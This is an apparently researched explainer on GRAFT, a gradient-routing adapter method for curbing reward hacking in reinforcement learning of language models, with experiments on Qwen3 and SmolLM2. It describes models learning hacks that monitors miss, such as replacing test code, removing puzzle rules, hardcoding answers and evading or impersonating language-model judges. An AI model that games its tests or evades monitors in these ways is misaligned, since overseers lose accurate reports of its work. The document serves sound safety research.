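In the gridworld, every available label was correct. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often depend on a monitor instead, such as a keyword search or a second language model that reads each attempt at a task. A monitor may miss the same kind of reward hacking every time. For this situation, Ward and colleagues designed GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), a form of gradient routing that uses flagged attempts to train extra parameters, which the developer later deletes. In their tests, it usually prevented even the hacks that the monitor could not detect.

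### How a penalty can teach undetected hacks

In one test environment, a small model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" The right answer earns a reward of 1. The reward also has a deliberate flaw. Each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" adds 0.1, up to a maximum bonus of 0.3. The monitor detects the last three words but not "indeed".

"A banana is yellow" therefore earns 1.0, while "A banana is actually yellow" and "A banana is indeed yellow" both earn 1.1. If the developer subtracts 2 from every flagged answer, the version with "actually" falls to −0.9. The version with "indeed" still earns 1.1, now the highest reward, so training favours the one hack that the monitor misses. Dropping flagged answers from training has a similar effect, since the version with "indeed" earns the most of the remaining answers. Ward and colleagues call a model that has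 learned to hack in undetected ways a monitor-exploiting policy.

This happens because the monitor's errors depend on how a hack is worded. If it missed half of all hacks at random, the same penalty would lower the average reward for "indeed yellow" to 0.1, and the plain answer would earn the most.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) lists cases from other research in which models learned to get past a language model judge. Some hacked too subtly for the judge to notice, and others impersonated it. A monitor that works well early in training can therefore miss hacking later.

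It is less clear how often penalties backfire in practice. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent reward hacking, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that tested its code. Without any intervention, the model hacked 79% of the time. Penalties based on poor monitors often prevented this. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity was only 80% accurate, yet penalizing what it flagged eliminated hacking in all three runs. A language-model judge with about 50% accuracy also gave some protection, because it caught 85–95% of the hacks. But it also flagged many honest answers, and the model learned less about programming.

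The benchmark showed some signs of evasion. In one run, the model's answers grew unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. But most of the benchmark's monitors had no blind spot as simple as a single word. Ward and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately chose environments where penalties fail, so their experiments show how GRAFT performs when this happens but not how often it happens.

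### How GRAFT updates the model

GRAFT starts from a finished model and freezes it. It then adds two small blocks of neurons to every layer, a retain adapter and a forget adapter:

output = MLP(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)

MLP is the layer's original block of neurons, x is its input, and g_R and g_F are the adapters, which both output zero at the start of training. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the two adapters together add about 0.7% to its size. Each training step has five parts:

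1. With both adapters on, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt.
2. The monitor flags the hacks it can detect, but the rewards stay the same.
3. The program calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how far its reward is above or below a baseline.
4. Unflagged answers update both adapters. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, with the gradient doubled.
5. On a separate set of anchor tasks, the model works with the forget adapter off, and the results update only the retain adapter.

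After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

GRAFT builds on GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that uses the average reward of each group as the baseline. GRAFT leaves flagged answers out of that average:

advantage = (r − mean reward of the unflagged answers) / (standard deviation of all rewards in the group)

If the monitor flags the whole group, the baseline is the average of all the rewards. The table applies this to four possible answers about the banana, before the division by the standard deviation:

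| Answer | Reward | Flagged | Ordinary GRPO | Penalty of 2 | GRAFT | Adapters that GRAFT updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 1.0 | No | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.3 | Both |
| Green | 0 | No | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.7 | Both |
| Actually yellow | 1.1 | Yes | +0.3 | −1.2 | +0.4 | Forget only |
| Indeed yellow | 1.1 | No | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.4 | Both |

The penalty creates a gap of 2 between the two hacks. GRAFT gives them the same advantage, so the model gains nothing by switching from "actually" to "indeed".

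GRAFT's baseline keeps the retain adapter from learning mostly to make the unflagged answers less likely. With the ordinary baseline, the flagged hack raises the group's average, so the advantages of the three unflagged answers add up to −0.3. With GRAFT's baseline, they add up to zero. But if only one answer in a group is unflagged, it is its own baseline, so its advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it.

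The doubling compensates for flagged answers changing only one adapter instead of two equally large ones. Without it, training would reinforce flagged hacks about half as strongly as unflagged ones. This would indirectly favour hacks the monitor misses, much as penalising flagged hacks does.

To keep Adam from cancelling the doubling, GRAFT estimates the gradient's size separately, using two running averages:

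m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)ḡ²

Here g is the gradient after masking and doubling, ḡ is the gradient before either change, and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change. The step is proportional to m/√v, so doubling g now doubles the step.

The adapters are blocks of neurons because LoRA adapters kept the behaviours apart less well. Ward and colleagues suggest this happens because two LoRA adapters change the same weight matrix, giving W + Δ₁ + Δ₂, so the output depends only on the sum. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ could be any matrices, every unflagged answer would give both exactly the same gradient, so they would tend to learn the same things. Separate blocks of neurons have their own internal activity and can develop differently.

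As the last row of the table shows, GRAFT still rewards the undetected hack and lets it update the retain adapter, so the mask alone cannot keep "indeed" out of the final model. Whether the word stays out depends on how the forget adapter changes the rest of training.

### Qwen3-8B and a number puzzle

The main reinforcement learning experiment used Qwen3-8B and an environment called Countdown-Code. The model has to reach a target by combining given numbers, using each exactly once. For instance, with 44, 19 and 35 and a target of 98, the answer is 44 + 19 + 35. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the code that tests it, and it gets full reward if the solution passes the returned test. It can therefore cheat in three main ways:

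- replace the test with one that always passes
- remove the rule that it must use each number exactly once
- change the numbers or the target to make the puzzle easier.

The monitor detected every case of the first hack and none of the others. Before reinforcement learning, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples that included hacks, so that it would explore them more consistently. It then hacked in 4.7% of its attempts.

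Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to replace the test in most attempts. Two of the three runs collapsed, and the model became much worse at solving puzzles in a version of the environment where hacking was impossible. With a penalty, it stopped replacing the test but removed the rule about the numbers in about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who saw only the monitor's flags might conclude that the penalized model never hacked.

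GRAFT reduced hacking of all kinds to 1.6%. Before the deletion, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of its attempts. A version that trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one still hacked about 22% of the time, so the reduction came from routing and not just from deleting half of the new parameters. The paper puts GRAFT's solve rate in the clean environment about 16 percentage points above the base model's, but its detailed results give 79.2% for GRAFT and 60.2% for the base model, a difference of 19 points. Training on the anchor tasks alone, which were ordinary programming problems, improved the puzzle score only slightly.

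The hacks the monitor could not detect never became common during this training, even with both adapters on. The experiment therefore shows that GRAFT avoided teaching them, but it does not show that deleting the forget adapter can remove them once the model has learned them.

Tests on two other programming environments give some evidence that the forget adapter learned more than one trick. Ward and colleagues gave both environments a format similar to the puzzle's. These are the results in percent:

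| Model | Hacking on HumanEval | Hacking on LeetCode | Task score on HumanEval | Task score on LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.4 | 11.5 | 60.5 | 28.7 |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | 8.7 | 39.6 | 67.0 | 27.2 |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.2 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 31.3 |

On LeetCode, the model with both adapters mostly hacked by writing the expected answers directly into its code, which it could not have learned from the puzzles. Deleting the forget adapter removed this behaviour too. But the effect depended on the prompt's format. In four of five other prompt variants, the model with both adapters hacked about as often as the base model, and deleting the forget adapter lowered its task score by 3 to 7 points.

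### Six toy environments

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2, a model with only 135 million parameters, in six simpler environments. Three of them, including the banana questions, reward the use of intensifiers such as "actually". The other three reward flattery, copying a list instead of sorting it, and repeating a phrase too many times. In each environment, half of the prompts give the model no opportunity to hack.

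Penalties and filtering both produced models that hacked almost exclusively in undetectable ways. With GRAFT and both adapters on, the models learned to hack but did not specifically avoid detection, and some kept using undetectable hacks throughout training. After the deletion, they hacked less than models trained with any other tested method and did better at the intended task than the base model. The results in these environments are evidence that deletion can remove hacks the monitor never flagged.

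The anchor updates were different here because suitable separate tasks were hard to find for such a weak model. Instead, the model was trained in the same environment with the forget adapter off, and flagged answers received a penalty of 2. This gave the retain adapter some chance to learn to evade the monitor, but only a fifth of the answers in each batch were anchor answers.

Without anchor updates, hacking stayed low on average, but performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two environments and below the base model's in a third. Training the complete model had never required the retain adapter to work alone, so the adapter sometimes could not. In Countdown-Code, the anchors made no significant difference. Without them, the score was 77.8% and hacking was 0.4%. Ward and colleagues suspect that longer training would have made the anchors necessary there too.

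In another test, the anchors were prompts that offered no opportunity to hack. GRAFT still eliminated hacking when there were 16 ordinary answers for every anchor answer. Penalties failed to eliminate it in five of the six environments, even when half the answers were anchors. It is unclear how much GRAFT contributed to task performance in this test, because training on the anchors without routing often improved it.

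The team also made the monitor miss some of the hacks it could normally detect. GRAFT led to less hacking than a penalty at every detection rate tested, and it often reduced hacking considerably even when the monitor flagged only 10% of these hacks. But GRAFT often did worse than the penalty on the intended task.

### Qwen3-32B and recorded solutions

The largest experiment used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. Qwen3-32B learned from other models' recorded attempts at multi-step programming tasks. Half of the attempts were hacks. A random fifth of the hacks were labelled and updated only the forget adapter. The unlabelled attempts, about 44% of which were hacks, updated both adapters, except for a random 1% that served as anchors.

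Ward and colleagues then tested the model on 99 new tasks with flawed grading. In one version of the test, the prompt told the model to look for flaws in the grading instead of solving the task. The GRAFT model did not hack on any task, while the untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked on about 30%. The GRAFT model solved as many tasks correctly as the model trained on filtered data. Without routing, the model hacked on about 80% of the tasks.

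Finding no hacks in 99 independent tries is consistent with a true hack rate of up to about 3%, and each method had only one training run. Ward and colleagues note that ignoring an instruction to hack may not be desirable, since the model is failing to do what the user asked. They treat the result as evidence that routing can reduce a tendency to hack.

Without the instruction, the differences were small, and most methods hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks. GRAFT without routing was among them, and it also solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT.

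Surprisingly, GRAFT reduced hacking below the level of a model never trained on hacks. A simple model suggests one possible explanation, which the paper does not test. It assumes that the log-odds of hacking are a constant plus r + f, where r comes from the retain adapter and f from the forget adapter. Half of the training examples are hacks, so training pushes the complete model towards hacking half of the time. But only 44% of the examples that update r are hacks, so once the complete model reaches 50%, r keeps falling and f keeps rising by the same amount for as long as training continues. Deleting f can then leave a model that hacks less than it did originally.

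### Encouraging hacking in order to prevent it

Several other methods encourage an unwanted behaviour during training and remove the encouragement afterwards. If something temporary already makes the model misbehave, training should build less of the behaviour into the permanent weights. In the two-weight model of absorption, where a + b must reach 1, fixing a temporary weight b at 0.6 would mean that a only has to reach 0.4.

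| Method | Temporary source of the behaviour | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | An instruction to misbehave | The model must already respond to the instruction |
| Preventative steering | A fixed vector added to the model's internal activity | The vector must produce the behaviour |
| Inoculation adapter | An adapter trained in advance and then frozen | Examples of the behaviour |
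| GRAFT | A forget adapter that learns during the main training | A monitor that detects some of the behaviour |

*Inoculation prompting*, a post by researchers who helped develop that method, describes preventative steering as a variant of the same idea. In Countdown-Code, both methods reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and both left the model worse at the puzzles than GRAFT did. But when Ward and colleagues made hacking impossible on half of the prompts, inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both hacking and puzzle performance. Inoculation prompting also needs no monitor during training, but its results varied widely in *Steering RL Training*, where the model hacked little after some runs and learned the hack almost completely in others.

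*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in nine settings where the training data showed one wanted and one unwanted trait. In one setting, the model learned to answer in French written in a cipher, and the aim was to keep the French but not the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because no instruction could make the original model use the cipher. Inoculation adapters still worked because an adapter could learn the cipher in advance. Averaged over all nine settings, the basic inoculation adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but preserved less of the wanted ones than prompting or steering did. Two variants that adjusted the adapter's strength preserved more. The uncertainty is too large to tell how big any overall advantage is.

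In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with inoculation prompting could behave well with no special instruction but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even if the new prompt asked for the opposite. Riché and colleagues found far fewer and weaker triggers of this kind with the basic inoculation adapter, although one variant had substantially more.

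There is still good evidence that inoculation prompting limits some of the harm from reward hacking. Riché and colleagues cite a result from commercial-scale reinforcement learning in which the prompting reduced the spread of reward hacking to other kinds of misbehaviour by 75–90%. That result concerns what else a model learns when it hacks, whereas GRAFT is meant to remove the hacking itself.

### Why undetected hacks might stay out of the retain adapter

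Ward and colleagues propose three mechanisms, and the banana example can illustrate each of them.

Once a model uses detected hacks, it may gain nothing by exploring others. For example, an answer that contains "actually", "exactly" and "quite" already earns the maximum bonus of 0.3, so adding "indeed" does not raise the reward. This explanation fits Countdown-Code, where the model learned to replace the test and the other hacks never became common. It cannot explain the experiment with Qwen3-32B, which used fixed training data, or the toy environments where the model kept producing undetectable hacks throughout training.

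The forget adapter may also inoculate the model by making undetected hacks likely before the retain adapter learns them. Reinforcing an answer that is already likely changes the weights less. For a simple choice with probability p, the derivative of log p with respect to the log-odds is 1 − p. If the forget adapter raises the probability of "indeed" from 0.1 to 0.9, the gradient from each rewarded use is a ninth as large. This is probably not the whole explanation, because in the Qwen3-32B experiment GRAFT outperformed an inoculation adapter that had learned from the labelled hacks in advance.

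The third mechanism is absorption, in which the forget adapter takes a larger share of each update. The forget adapter may already contain a neuron that responds to colour questions and makes intensifiers more likely. Training on an answer with "indeed" can then strengthen that neuron's output, while the retain adapter would have to develop a similar neuron from scratch.

This meaning of absorption is narrower than Cloud and colleagues' definition, which also covers what Ward and colleagues call inoculation. The two-weight model, for example, illustrates only inoculation.

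The evidence for the narrower effect is weak. In exploratory tests, gradient sizes did not differ strongly between the adapters, unlike in Shilov and colleagues' bilingual model. However, gradient size is an imperfect measure of absorption.

### When GRAFT fails

If hacking earns much more reward than honest work, the complete model may hack all the time, leaving no honest answers for training to reinforce. This happened in a harder version of the sorting environment. Normally, the prompts that don't reward copying the list contain a clear formatting instruction. When the team removed it, the model copied the list on every prompt and never learned to sort. GRAFT could not help because it leaves the reward unchanged. A penalty did slightly better because it made honest sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

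Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter. Honest answers update both adapters, so deleting that adapter may remove part of what the model learned from them. Anchor updates help prevent this, but they work best with tasks that offer no opportunity to hack. Such tasks may be hard to find. Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks that developers can check thoroughly.

GRAFT can also fail to remove hacks if the forget adapter learns something too specific. In the addition environment, the monitor originally detected "indeed" but not the other three intensifiers. When Ward and colleagues reversed this, the final model hacked about 60% of the time. Similar reversals in two other environments mostly did no harm, which they attribute to the large share of hacks that remained detectable.

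The share of hacks that are detectable at the start of training does not seem to predict success by itself. Judging by the original model's answers, that share was only about a fifth in the reversed addition environment, but it was about the same in the banana environment, where GRAFT worked. Success may depend on which hacks become common as training continues, and on whether the model treats the words as interchangeable.

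Developers can combine routing with penalties. They could penalize what a reliable monitor flags and use a less reliable one only for routing. With a single monitor, they could apply a penalty in part of the training, as the anchor updates in the toy environments did. GRAFT's reinforcement learning tests used simple rules as monitors and single-response tasks, so how GRAFT would work with a language model as the monitor or with long tasks is still unclear.

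### Routing without labels

A monitor has to recognize at least some hacks, which may be impossible if nobody knows what they look like. Ward and colleagues point to a July 2026 blog post whose author tried to do without labels for the model's own attempts. The author wrote about 20 pairs of honest and cheating solutions, ran them through Qwen3-4B and averaged the differences in the model's internal activity. The author meant to use the resulting direction to identify hacks during training and route their gradients into a removable adapter.

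In the first results, the trained model hacked in 32.3% of the tests without routing and in none with it. But a placebo direction, made from texts about vampires and werewolves, also reduced hacking to zero, and a random direction reduced it to 9.4%.

This happened because the author, to save time, had added hacks from another source to each batch early in training, but no honest solutions from that source. The directions only had to separate the added text from the model's own, which many unrelated directions could do. When all the attempts came from the model itself, none of the directions made without labels identified hacks reliably. None scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to avoiding false alarms.

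The author then dropped the routing and used the direction only to set the adapters' starting weights. One adapter started out tuned towards hacking and the other towards honest solutions, in the hope that each would attract the matching updates. After training, the model's hack rate was 0.529 with both adapters on and 0.195 with the hacking adapter removed, a 63% reduction.

The control makes this result less convincing. When the two starting directions were swapped, the final model hacked at a rate of 0.22, only slightly higher than without the swap, and its rate of correct solutions was 0.15 instead of 0.172. The test set contained just 32 problems, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Much of the reduction in hacking may have come from removing half of the trained adapter, regardless of which behaviour that half was supposed to contain.
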